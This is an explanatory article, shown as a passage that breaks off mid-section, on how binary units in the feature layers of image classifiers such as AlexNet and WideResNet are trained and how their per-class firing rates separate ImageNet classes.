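# How single binary units in image classifiers separate classes

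## What is a unit in an image classifier, and what does it mean for it to fire?

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a photograph to one category from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "whippet". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long series of simple calculations. Training sets the constants in these calculations using many photographs with known labels. The calculations turn a photograph into one list of numbers after another, and each number is the output of a *unit*, which many papers call a neuron. Units usually output values on a continuous scale, but a *binary unit* outputs only 1 or 0, and it fires when it outputs 1.

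In *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*, Wu, Lin and Tang (2015) trained a classifier whose last layer before the answer consisted of binary units. Some of these units fired for every image of certain classes and for no image of certain others, although they had trained the network only for correct answers and binary outputs. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) saw the same tendency in newer networks in *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations*. Much of the interest in such units comes from the hope that they are easy to interpret, since they have only two states and divide the classes cleanly.

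### From pixels to class scores

Wu and colleagues worked with AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper). AlexNet has 60 million adjustable constants and about 650,000 units. It is small by present standards, but its general design is still common.

A photograph enters AlexNet as a grid of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, about 155,000 numbers in all. The network processes these numbers in stages called *layers*. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by constants (its *weights*), adds the products and one more constant (its *bias*), and passes the sum through a fixed function, the *activation function*. The result is the unit's output, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

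AlexNet's first five layers are convolutional. Each unit in these layers takes input from only a small patch, and the network applies the same set of weights, called a *filter*, across the whole image, so a filter for some edge or texture responds wherever it occurs. After the fifth layer, the image has been reduced to a 6 by 6 grid, with the responses of 256 filters at each position. The next two layers, fc6 and fc7, are fully connected, which means that every unit takes input from all the outputs of the layer before. Their outputs no longer explicitly encode position in the image. The 4,096 units of fc7 make up the *feature layer*, the last layer before the network computes its answer.

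The answer comes from the *linear readout*, which gives every class c a score:

score(c) = Σⱼ w(j,c) · h(j) + b(c)

Here h(j) is the output of unit j in the feature layer, w(j,c) is the weight that connects unit j to class c, and b(c) is the bias of class c. The sum runs over all 4,096 units. With 1,000 classes the readout therefore holds about 4.1 million weights. A final step, the *softmax*, turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

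p(c) = exp(score(c)) / Σₖ exp(score(k))

Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

Suppose a classifier has three feature units and two classes, "whippet" and "tabby cat". For one photograph, the units output 1.5, 0 and 2. The weights for "whippet" are 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights for "tabby cat" are −1, 3 and 0.5, and both biases are 0. "Whippet" then scores 3 + 0 + 1 = 4, and "tabby cat" scores −1.5 + 0 + 1 = −0.5, so softmax gives "whippet" about 99 per cent. The third unit has the largest output but does nothing to separate the two classes, because its weight is the same for both. A unit's effect on the choice between two classes depends on both its output and the difference between its weights for them.

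Like AlexNet, other image classifiers have a feature layer and a linear readout. Park and colleagues treat any image classifier as a feature extractor followed by a linear classifier. They apply this view to ResNet and WideResNet, two later convolutional designs, and to the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and computes how they relate to one another.

### ImageNet and the other image collections

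The 1,000 classes come from the part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that was used for a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the competition set used from 2012 onward has 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class, as well as 50 validation images and 100 test images per class. Each photograph has only one label, even if it also shows other things.

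ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups words of the same meaning into sets (*synsets*) and arranges the sets in a hierarchy from general to specific. For example, a whippet is a kind of dog, and a dog is a kind of mammal. The organisers chose the 1,000 classes so that none is an ancestor of another, so the list has 120 dog breeds but no general "dog" class. Some other parts of the hierarchy contribute very few classes. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), only three are in the branch for persons: groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

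Because of this origin, researchers can look up the broader categories above any class. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) uses 55 of these categories, including plant, tool and vehicle, to add labels to ImageNet's images automatically. Ordinary training doesn't use the hierarchy. It uses one class number per image, and those numbers don't indicate that a whippet is closer to another dog than to a school bus. If a unit fires for all the dogs and none of the vehicles, the grouping must have come from something other than the labels, most plausibly the images.

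The labels are mostly accurate. The organisers collected candidate images through search engines and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each image showed the intended object. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 errors, a precision of 99.7 per cent. At that rate, a class of 1,300 training photographs would contain about four mislabelled ones, so a unit reported to fire for *all* the images of a class may also be firing for a few that don't show the intended object.

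This research also uses three smaller image collections. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as deer and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images, at the same size, in 100 classes. CUB-200 has photographs of 200 bird species, many of which an untrained person could not tell apart.

### Why early units were binary and later ones were not

Binary units predate AlexNet by half a century. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron in 1958. Its units used the *step function*, or Heaviside function, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum is zero or more and 0 otherwise. They were modeled on nerve cells, which either send an impulse or do not.

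The trouble was training. The standard method, gradient descent, runs an image through the network, measures the error in the answer, and works out for every weight how the error would change if that weight grew slightly. It then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. For a weight that leads into a unit, calculus gives the rate of change as a product:

(change in error per change in the unit's output) × (slope of the activation function) × (input on that weight)

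A step function is flat on both sides of its jump, so its slope is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. A slope of 0 makes the whole product 0. Suppose the weighted sum is 2.0 and a small change to a weight would raise it to 2.1. The unit outputs 1 in both cases, so the error doesn't change and gives no information about which way to move the weight. Weights in earlier layers have the same problem, because they affect the error through the same flat function. Researchers devised other training methods for step units around 1990, but Wu and colleagues note that these worked only on toy examples with a single layer between input and output.

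Networks became trainable when smooth functions replaced the step. The *sigmoid*, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), rises gradually from 0 to 1 and has a nonzero slope everywhere. In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used sigmoid units when they popularized backpropagation, an efficient way to compute all these products layer by layer. But the sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, and it falls below 0.00005 at a weighted sum of 10. In a stack of five sigmoid layers, the slopes alone multiply to at most 0.001. This *vanishing gradient* problem leaves the first layers with very little signal from the error.

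The *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, eased this problem. A ReLU outputs max(0, x), which is the weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs, so the activation function does not shrink a signal that passes back through many active units. AlexNet uses ReLUs, and they became the usual choice. Wu and colleagues and Park and colleagues both returned to binary outputs by training with a sloped function and replacing it with the true step afterwards.

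### When does a unit fire?

With a ReLU, it is not always clear whether a unit has fired. A unit that outputs 0 has clearly not fired, and one that outputs 8 in a layer where most values are below 2 has clearly responded strongly, but an output of 0.01 could be counted either way.

One definition counts a unit as firing whenever its output is positive. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) applied this rule to AlexNet by setting every positive output to 1 and leaving the rest at 0. It found that 21.6 per cent of the outputs of layer fc7 were positive on average, so about 885 of the layer's 4,096 units fire for a typical picture. The rule makes no distinction between outputs of 0.01 and 8, although they affect the readout of an ordinary network very differently.

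Any firing threshold above zero is arbitrary, because the size of a ReLU unit's output has no meaning apart from the weights that follow it. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's answer unchanged for every image, but a unit that used to output 0.01 now outputs 1. A threshold such as 0.5 can therefore pick out different units in two networks that behave identically. When Agrawal and colleagues measured how strongly filters favour particular classes, they avoided choosing a threshold by computing their measure at all thresholds and taking the area under the resulting curve.

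A binary unit avoids this difficulty. Its output is 1 or 0, and multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 100 doesn't change any output. The readout is also simpler, because score(c) is just b(c) plus the weights of the units that fire. If a binary unit has a mean output of 0.5 over the images of deer, it fired for exactly half of them, whereas a ReLU unit with the same mean may have given 0.5 for every image, or 5 for a tenth of them and 0 for the rest. Wu and colleagues give this clear definition of firing as a reason for studying binary networks, apart from the memory and computing time that they save.

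Two nearly identical photographs can put a unit in opposite states, because a weighted sum of 0.001 produces a 1 and a sum of −0.001 produces a 0. The choice of which state to call firing is a convention. If we replace a feature unit's output h with 1 − h, reverse the sign of its outgoing weights, and add the old weights to the class biases, every class score stays the same. An output of 0 therefore gives the readout as much information as an output of 1, and a unit that "fires for animals" could be replaced by one that fires for everything else without changing the scores.

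### One unit or the whole pattern

A unit that fires for photographs of whippets may stand for whippets on its own, or it may be one element of a pattern that identifies a whippet only together with hundreds of other units. Neuroscientists have long debated the same question about neurons in the brain, and researchers who study artificial networks have adopted their vocabulary.

At one extreme is the *grandmother cell*, which *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) defines as a neuron that responds only to one specific, complex and meaningful stimulus, such as the sight of one's grandmother. The name comes from a humorous story that Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In it, a surgeon finds the brain cells that respond only to a mother and removes them from a patient, who still understands what a mother is but has lost all notion of his own. The surgeon then moves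 on to grandmother cells. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967, calling the cells "gnostic" neurons. A brain could have many cells that respond identically to the same grandmother, so losing one or two need not mean losing the ability to recognize her.

The opposite extreme is the *distributed code*. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines it as a code in which each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many things. One cell might respond to wrinkles and another to white hair, while only the combination identifies the grandmother. Hinton and colleagues grant that one unit per thing is easier to understand and build, but they argue for the distributed code largely because it helps a network generalise. When a network learns that chimpanzees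 like onions, it changes the connections of the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so the new knowledge partly carries over. With one unit per animal, this would require an additional mechanism.

One position in between is Horace Barlow's 1972 suggestion that a small number of cells, which he called "cardinal" cells, together represent a percept. The dispute about the brain was far from over in 2013, when Roy listed prominent researchers on both sides in *An extension of the localist representation theory*.

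Agrawal and colleagues made the idea of a grandmother cell measurable in image classifiers. A grandmother unit for cats must fire strongly for all cats (high *recall*) and for nothing else (high *precision*). A unit whose ten strongest responses are all to pictures of cats may still fail this test, because it may ignore most other cats. Applying the test also requires deciding what the unit is supposed to represent. In *The Value of Failure in Science*, Barwich (2019) finds the same ambiguity in neuroscience, where researchers seldom specified whether the cell was for *my* grandmother or for grandmothers in general. The problem is acute in ImageNet, which includes 120 dog breeds. If a unit fires for every image of these breeds and for nothing else, it is a perfect dog detector, but as a whippet detector it has perfect recall and a precision of only 1 in 120, assuming equal numbers of images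 per breed.

The size of the feature layer does not determine which kind of code a network uses. With 4,096 units, fc7 could give each of the 1,000 classes its own unit, but a distributed code could use as few as ten binary units, which have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. For example, if the classes are numbered from 0 to 999, each unit can output one binary digit of the image's class number. A linear readout can decode this if each class gives weight 1 to the units whose digit is 1 in its own number, weight −1 to the other units, and has a bias of minus the count of 1s in its number. The correct class then scores 0 and every other class scores below 0. In such a network, the unit for the last digit would fire for every image of the 500 odd-numbered classes, which would have nothing in common except their odd numbers, and for no image of the other 500.

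## How can a network be made to answer in zeros and ones?

The simplest way to get binary units is to train an ordinary network and then turn each output into 0 or 1. This *thresholding after training* barely harms some networks but ruins others, so researchers have also devised activation functions that push the outputs towards 0 and 1 during training.

### Thresholding an ordinary network

Agrawal and colleagues thresholded the outputs of AlexNet's units at zero and trained a new linear classifier on the resulting zeros and ones. They tested it on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of about 10,000 photographs with 20 classes of object. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which is high when the classifier ranks the photographs that contain an object above those that don't, averaged over the 20 classes. With the units of fc7, mAP fell only from 74.1 to 73.7 per cent, and with fc6 from 71.7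 to 71.5. Near the top of AlexNet, the classifier can therefore rely mostly on which units respond rather than how strongly they do. mAP fell more with the convolutional layers, from 65.6 to 60.8 for the fifth and from 25.1 to 17.7 for the first.

Jung, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations*, ran a harsher test by retraining nothing. They replaced the outputs of one layer at a time with the on/off pattern, rescaled to match the layer's original total. In a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed close to the original when they replaced the outputs of the last convolutional layer, but dropped when they replaced those of a middle layer. VGG16, a deeper network trained on ImageNet, showed the same tendency with more fluctuation.

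The on/off pattern also preserves much of what the image looked like. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to redraw a photograph from AlexNet's features alone. From fc6 and fc7 it produced blurred pictures with the right colours and roughly the right layout. They then set every non-zero output to one fixed value, chosen to keep the length of the feature vector the same, and the redrawn pictures hardly changed. They concluded that virtually all the information about the image in fc6 lies in which units are non-zero. Setting a random half of the units to zero degraded the pictures more than discarding all the magnitudes. Training for classification seems to matter, since networks of the same design that they trained to reproduce images were very sensitive to both changes. The test can only detect information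 that the second network can use, and its pictures were blurred to begin with.

Wu and colleagues, by contrast, measured a loss of accuracy when they thresholded the feature layer without changing the readout. Accuracy fell from 56.66 to 53.67 per cent on ImageNet, and much further on CIFAR-10, from 75.40 to 38.04 per cent.

Thresholding the feature units without changing the readout can produce wrong answers. In the earlier example, three feature units have weights 2, −1 and 0.5 for "whippet" and −1, 3 and 0.5 for "tabby cat". If a photograph of a whippet produces the outputs 2, 0.1 and 0, "whippet" scores 4 − 0.1 = 3.9 and "tabby cat" scores −2 + 0.3 = −1.7. Thresholding at zero changes the outputs to 1, 1 and 0, so "whippet" scores 1 and "tabby cat" scores 2. The answer is now wrong because the second unit's weak response counts as much as the first unit's strong one.

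Retraining the readout on the zeros and ones recovered some of the lost accuracy, bringing it back up to 62.39 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 54.06 per cent on ImageNet. About 24 of the 37 points lost on CIFAR-10 therefore came from a readout that no longer suited its inputs, and retraining did not recover the other 13. Agrawal and colleagues trained a fresh classifier on the binary features, which probably explains part of their much smaller loss but can't explain all of it. Wu and colleagues give no reason why accuracy fell so much more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

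Newer networks can also lose accuracy when their units are made binary. Park and colleagues thresholded the feature layer of a WideResNet at each unit's median output, so that every unit fires for about half the images. Accuracy fell from 95.6 to 90.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 79.2 to 70.7 per cent on CIFAR-100.

### Training with a slope that steepens

Wu and colleagues wanted a function that behaves like a ReLU early in training and like a step at the end. Their *bounded rectifier* is

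f(y) = min(max(ky + 0.5, 0), 1)

where y is the unit's weighted sum and k is a slope. The function is a straight ramp through 0.5, cut off at 0 below and at 1 above. The ramp runs from y = −0.5/k to y = 0.5/k, so it gets narrower as k grows.

Suppose a photograph gives y = 0.03. With k = 1, the unit outputs 0.53, close to the midpoint between 0 and 1, and with k = 10 it outputs 0.8. With k = 100, the formula inside the brackets gives 3.5, which the cut-off reduces to 1. For y = −0.03, the three outputs are 0.47, 0.2 and 0. A steeper ramp thus turns small differences in the weighted sum into outputs at or near 0 or 1.

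Making the function steeper narrows its ramp, so fewer inputs produce a gradient. At y = 0.03 the slope is 1 when k = 1 and 10 when k = 10, but it is 0 when k = 100, because the input now lies beyond the ramp. From then on, this photograph has no influence on the unit's incoming weights. A network that started with k = 100 would have much the same trouble as one with step functions, so Wu and colleagues start at k = 1 and let k grow.

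The slope is a trainable constant like the weights, and each unit of fc7 has its own. Strictly speaking it is redundant, since multiplying a unit's weights and bias by k has the same effect. Nor does the upper cut-off have to limit what the network can compute. If a unit's weighted sum never exceeds M, setting k = 1/M and lowering the bias by M/2 makes the output max(y, 0)/M, where y is the original sum. This is a ReLU on a smaller scale, and the next layer can undo the scaling. (Wu and colleagues argue for the same conclusion without the shift in the bias, but their version also lets negative sums through.)

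Training for correct answers alone gives the slopes no strong reason to become steep. Wu and colleagues therefore add a reward to the error that training minimises:

−log|k|

This term is 0 at k = 1, about −2.3 at k = 10 and about −4.6 at k = 100. It has no lower limit, so a steeper slope always reduces the total a little further. Its gradient is proportional to 1/k, so it shrinks as the slope grows, which keeps training stable. If only this term acted on k, k would grow roughly as the square root of the number of training steps, and going from 10 to 100 would take about 100 times as long as going from 1 to 10. Wu and colleagues also tried 1/|k| and 1/k² as penalties, and neither worked better than the logarithm.

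Training has two phases. In the first, the reward is small and the network mainly learns to classify; by the end, 70 to 90 per cent of the outputs are already 0 or 1. In the second, a much larger reward pushes the remaining outputs toward 0 or 1. Finally, Wu and colleagues replace the bounded rectifier with a step function that jumps at y = 0. The step function leaves every 0 and 1 unchanged and rounds any values in between, so an output of 0.8 becomes 1.

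The table gives their accuracies in per cent when only the feature layer is binary. An arrow marks the swap to a step function. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Feature layer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU | 99.11 | 75.40 | 56.66 |
| ReLU, thresholded after training | 95.38 | 38.04 | 53.67 |
| The same, with the readout retrained | 98.37 | 62.39 | 54.06 |
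| Bounded rectifier, first phase | 99.21 → 99.12 | 75.60 → 74.10 | 56.22 → 54.69 |
| Bounded rectifier, second phase | 99.22 → 99.22 | 75.96 → 75.76 | 56.23 → 56.13 |

On ImageNet, the swap lowers accuracy by 1.53 points after the first phase and only 0.10 after the second, so the second phase works as intended. The finished binary network is about half a point less accurate than the ordinary one on ImageNet and slightly more accurate on the two smaller collections. With unreasonably long training, Wu and colleagues could make 99.9 per cent of the units binary 99.9 per cent of the time, but accuracy stayed the same.

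The resulting code is less *sparse* than a thresholded ReLU code. With bounded rectifiers, 42 per cent of the outputs on ImageNet are ones, so about 1,700 units fire for each picture. In AlexNet's ordinary fc7, only about 22 per cent of the units fire for a typical picture. A unit that fires for 42 per cent of images can also carry more information, up to 0.98 bits per image compared with about 0.76 bits at 22 per cent, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Findings about units trained this way therefore needn't hold for the units of an ordinary network after thresholding.

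### Wrong gradient or wrong function

A bounded rectifier passes back no gradient once its input leaves the ramp. Later methods try to keep some gradient there. Some use the true step function in the network and train with a substitute gradient, while others train with the exact gradient of a function that approximates the step.

The *straight-through estimator* uses a false gradient, replacing the step's slope of 0 with 1, as if the unit passed its weighted sum straight through. Bengio, Léonard and Courville named the method in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) and applied it to units that fire at random, with a probability that depends on the weighted sum. *SURGE* (2026), a paper on training binary networks, traces the idea back to Rosenblatt's perceptron.

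Because the outputs are exactly 0 or 1 throughout training, the network needs no swap at the end. But the estimator treats every rise in the weighted sum as a rise in the output, so an update may rest on an effect that doesn't occur. Many researchers use the estimator only for weighted sums between −1 and 1 and set the gradient to 0 elsewhere, which again discards information. Both faults seem to reduce accuracy somewhat. *SURGE* adds a side branch of ordinary, non-binary calculations that supplies extra gradient during training and is removed afterwards. In a small binary ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 87.4 to 87.7 per cent when the branch corrected only the gradients outside the range, to 87.6 when it corrected only those inside, and to 88.0 when it corrected both.

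There is some theory on why a false gradient works. In *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, Ying (2026) analyses a network with one layer of binary units. Under certain conditions, the straight-through estimator makes exactly the same updates as gradient descent on a different error function, which is convex and so has no misleading local minima. The proof doesn't extend to deep image classifiers.

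Park and colleagues instead approximate the step function and use the exact gradient of the approximation. The obvious candidate is a *scaled sigmoid*, σ(βx), where x is the weighted sum and a large β makes the curve steep. But as x moves away from zero, the gradient shrinks roughly as exp(−β|x|), so a curve steep enough to resemble a step has almost no gradient for inputs of ordinary size.

Their *Heavy-Tailed Activation Function* (HTAF) separates the two effects:

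HTAF(x) = σ(a₁ tanh(a₀x))

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and a₀ and a₁ are positive constants chosen before training. By the chain rule, the slope of HTAF is

a₀a₁ · σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) · (1 − tanh²(a₀x)), with z = a₁ tanh(a₀x)

At x = 0 the slope is a₀a₁/4. Far from zero it shrinks roughly as exp(−2a₀|x|), at a rate that depends only on a₀, because tanh never exceeds 1 and so the outer sigmoid's input never exceeds a₁. A small a₀ with a large a₁ therefore gives a curve that is steep in the middle and keeps some gradient at the sides.

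With a₀ = 2 and a₁ = 11, for example, HTAF has a slope of 5.5 at x = 0, the same as a scaled sigmoid with β = 22. At x = 1, the scaled sigmoid's slope is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, while HTAF's is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 6,000 times as large. At x = 2, the slopes are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the scaled sigmoid and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for HTAF. HTAF's gradient is still small there, but repeated updates can add up to a change.

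The product of 22 comes from Park and colleagues' requirement that the output be within 0.1 of the true step for all inputs beyond ±0.1. They prove that for large a₁, the smallest product that meets this requirement approaches 10 · log 9, or about 22. Their theory supports using a very small a₀, but extreme values made training unstable in their experiments.

### Accuracy with a binary feature layer

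Park and colleagues compared the methods in the feature layer of a WideResNet. The first two columns of figures give accuracy with binary outputs. The last gives the share of outputs on CIFAR-10 that were already within 0.01 of 0 or 1 before the swap to binary outputs. All figures are percentages.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Nearly binary before the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTAF | 96.1 | 79.5 | 98.4 |
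| Scaled sigmoid, β = 50 | 95.7 | 78.6 | 40.4 |
| Scaled sigmoid, β = 1,000 | 79.3 | 56.3 | 99.7 |
| Straight-through estimator | 94.3 | 74.8 | 100 |
| Thresholding after training | 90.0 | 70.7 | – |

The scaled sigmoid shows the conflict between steepness and gradient. At β = 1,000 its outputs are almost all binary but the network learns badly, while at β = 50 it learns well but most outputs are still in between. The β = 50 version still finishes less than a point behind HTAF, so rounding many intermediate outputs did little harm. HTAF's clearer advantage is that its units' outputs are already mostly 0 or 1 before the swap, which left its accuracy unchanged on both collections.

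The name "straight-through estimator" covers several methods, so the result for it needs careful interpretation. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes the crude version, with a constant slope of 1, from one derived for units that fire at random. Park and colleagues tried several *surrogate* slopes, including the slope of a sigmoid, and kept the best, rather than using either version in its plain form.

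They also put HTAF into three kinds of network and compared each with its ordinary version. The next table shows the ordinary network's accuracy before the arrow and the binary network's after it. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 100,000 images.

| | ResNet | WideResNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6 → 94.6 | 95.7 → 96.1 | 96.7 → 96.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.0 → 80.8 | 78.2 → 79.5 | 88.6 → 89.0 |
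| CUB-200 | 74.5 → 74.8 | 77.5 → 77.3 | 87.1 → 88.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 72.1 → 72.2 | 85.7 → 85.4 | 86.7 → 86.6 |

The largest loss of accuracy in the twelve comparisons is 0.3 points. The gains are less certain. The ordinary WideResNet scored 78.2 per cent on CIFAR-100 in this comparison but 79.2 in the thresholding experiment, and using the higher score would shrink the gain from 1.3 points to 0.3. It is safer to conclude that a binary feature layer barely lowers accuracy than that it raises it. Park and colleagues did not train on the full ImageNet, so the best evidence for that collection is still the 2015 result on AlexNet.

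### The cost of making every layer binary

Accuracy holds up so well because only one layer is binary. When an early layer discards information, later layers cannot recover it. When Wu and colleagues thresholded every layer of an ordinary AlexNet, accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent, the rate of random guessing among 1,000 classes. Training with bounded rectifiers in every layer raised it to 43.33 per cent, compared with 55.10 per cent for the ordinary network in that comparison. Doubling the number of channels in each layer raised the binary network's accuracy further, to 49.51 per cent. Making the second and third convolutional layers and fc7 binary caused no loss, so the damage came from the other layers.

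The choice of training method also matters more here, because the gradient has to pass through many steep functions. With binary outputs throughout a WideResNet, Park and colleagues reached 88.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with HTAF, 83.3 with the straight-through estimator and 74.5 with the scaled sigmoid. The scaled sigmoid had nearly matched HTAF in the feature layer. HTAF doesn't eliminate vanishing gradients. In tests on a small dataset of measurements of abalone, a shellfish, the gradient still vanished in a network with five hidden layers, and lowering a₀ did not reliably restore it.

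Engineers accept such losses to save memory and computing time, and many also make the weights binary, which in theory cuts memory by a factor of 32. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, *SURGE* reports 69.6 per cent accuracy for the ordinary network and 62.0 for the fully binary one, or 66.7 with longer, two-stage training.

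## What do the firing rates of each class show?

A binary feature layer turns each photograph into a list of zeros and ones, with one value per unit. Two photographs of whippets rarely produce the same list, so a single list doesn't show how a unit responds to whippets in general. Researchers average each unit's output over all the images of a class and collect the averages in a table called the *firing matrix*.

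### Making and reading the table

The entry for class c and unit j is the class firing rate

P(c,j) = (1/n(c)) · Σᵢ h(i,j)

where the sum runs over the n(c) images of class c, and h(i,j) is the output of unit j, 0 or 1, for image i. To fill in the table, one chooses a set of labelled images and runs each of them through the finished network. For every image, one adds the list of zeros and ones to a running total for the class on its label. Dividing the totals by the number of images in the class gives one row. The network's own answers play no part in this, so a whippet that the network mistakes for a greyhound still counts as a whippet.

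Averaging suits binary units because their mean output is the share of images that make them fire. A mean of exactly 1 means that the unit fired for every image, whereas a ReLU unit's mean output can't guarantee this, however high it is. The firing matrix loses information about which units fire together. For example, two units with a rate of 0.5 for whippets may fire for the same half of the photographs or for opposite halves.

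Here is an invented firing matrix for six classes and three units, with 50 images per class:

| Class | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whippet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Beagle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Goldfish | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Robin | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| School bus | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Teapot | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

Wu and colleagues call a class *positive* for a unit if all its images make the unit fire, and *negative* if none do. The remaining classes are *ambiguous*. Unit A has four positive classes, two negative ones and no ambiguous ones, so it separates the animals from the artefacts. Unit B separates the dogs from the fish and the bird, but the school bus and the teapot are ambiguous. For unit C, every class is ambiguous. Units B and C both fire for about half of the 300 images, so we can't tell from a unit's overall firing rate whether the unit separates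 classes.

### Four units from the 2015 network

Wu and colleagues computed this table for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and the 4,096 units of their binary fc7, about 4.1 million cells. They found that some units have both positive and negative classes, and they plotted the columns of four units. Unit 1 distinguishes animals from artefacts. Unit 2 distinguishes dogs from birds, fishes and reptiles, but this description doesn't cover other classes, such as vehicles or furniture. Units 3 and 4 don't follow any obvious category, so Wu and colleagues looked at the images to find out what their classes have in common.

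Wu and colleagues write of "some neurons" but give no count, so it is hard to judge how common such units are. The four examples may be typical of the layer or the clearest cases among its 4,096 units. They also don't say whether they averaged over training or validation images. They give no firing matrix for an ordinary AlexNet after thresholding, so we can't tell whether training for binary outputs produced these units or only made them visible.

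The only figure reported for the whole layer is that 42 per cent of its outputs are ones. If every class has the same number of images, the average over all cells of the matrix is therefore 0.42. This average doesn't show how much the cells differ, because it would be the same if 42 per cent of the cells were 1 and the rest 0, or if every cell were 0.42.

### How much a rate of 0 or 1 proves

A rate of 1 means that the unit fired for every image tested, which is weaker than firing for every possible image of the class. Suppose that in the long run a unit stays silent for a share m of a class's images. The probability of seeing no miss in n images is

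(1 − m)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest miss rate compatible with observing no misses, at the 95 per cent confidence level. This rate is about 3/n. The table gives it for ImageNet's 50 validation images per class and for its smallest and largest training classes.

| Images of the class, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 732 | 0.41% |
| 1,300 | 0.23% |

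The training images give a much tighter limit, but training fitted the network's weights to them, so units may respond to them more consistently than to new images. The validation images avoid this problem, but their limit is near 6 per cent.

With 4.1 million cells, some rates of exactly 1 will be due to chance. If 100,000 cells had a true miss rate of 6 per cent, about 4,500 of them would show no miss in 50 images. With a true miss rate of 1 per cent, about 60,000 would. But chance can't explain the whole pattern, because a unit that fired for 42 per cent of images regardless of class would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹ of firing for all 50 images of a given class. Positive classes therefore reflect a real difference between classes, though for some of them the unit may fire nearly always rather than always.

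Pooling the positive classes does not give a valid, tighter limit on the miss rate, because a class counts as positive only if the unit fired on all of its images. For example, a unit with 300 positive classes and 50 images per class has fired 15,000 times without a miss, but this does not show that its miss rate is below 0.02 per cent. A sound test would pick the positive classes with one set of images and measure the miss rate with another.

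Labelling errors also limit what "all images" of a class means. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated ImageNet's whole validation set using seven trained annotators and AI models. They found that about 12 per cent of the original labels are wrong, or six in a typical class of 50. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge, and one labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an almost identical snake from another continent. Russakovsky and colleagues had checked a sample of the test images and estimated an error rate of only 0.3 per cent. The organisers had split one pool of images at random into the validation and test sets, so the gap between the estimates must come mostly from how strictly each group checked the labels.

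The effect of these errors depends on the unit. A viper labelled as another snake is still an animal, so the error wouldn't affect a unit that separates animals from artefacts. But if a unit that separates the two snakes responded correctly to every photograph, the wrong labels would give it a rate slightly below 1 for one class and slightly above 0 for the other, and both classes would count as ambiguous.

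Many photographs also contain objects other than the one in their label. Volkov and colleagues found objects from several ImageNet classes in 33.3 per cent of the validation images, and no object from any of the 1,000 classes in 3.8 per cent. The other objects they marked in one photograph labelled "computer mouse" included a keyboard, a desk, a sweatshirt and a mobile phone. The label usually reflects the search term that found the photograph, which may not describe the most prominent object. If unit 1 fires for every photograph of some dog breed, it fires even when the dog is lying on a sofa. A class such as "dogsled" may well be ambiguous, because its photographs often include both an artefact and animals.

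### Are ordinary networks any different?

In *On the Behavior of Convolutional Nets for Feature Extraction*, Garcia-Gasulla, Parés and colleagues (2017) studied how units in an ordinary network, VGG16, respond to each class. They examined 12,416 features, including every unit in its fc6 and fc7 layers, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and ten other image collections. They write that units "do not activate binarily depending on the class", even for the classes the network was trained on, and that each unit instead gives fuzzy information about each class.

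Because the outputs of these units are continuous, an average was not enough. A signed version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compares the distribution of each unit's outputs over each class with the distribution over all other images. For any output value, each of the two groups has some share of images at or below it, and the statistic is the difference between these shares at the value where they differ most. It is 1 if the class's outputs all lie above the others, −1 if they all lie below, and 0 if the distributions are identical.

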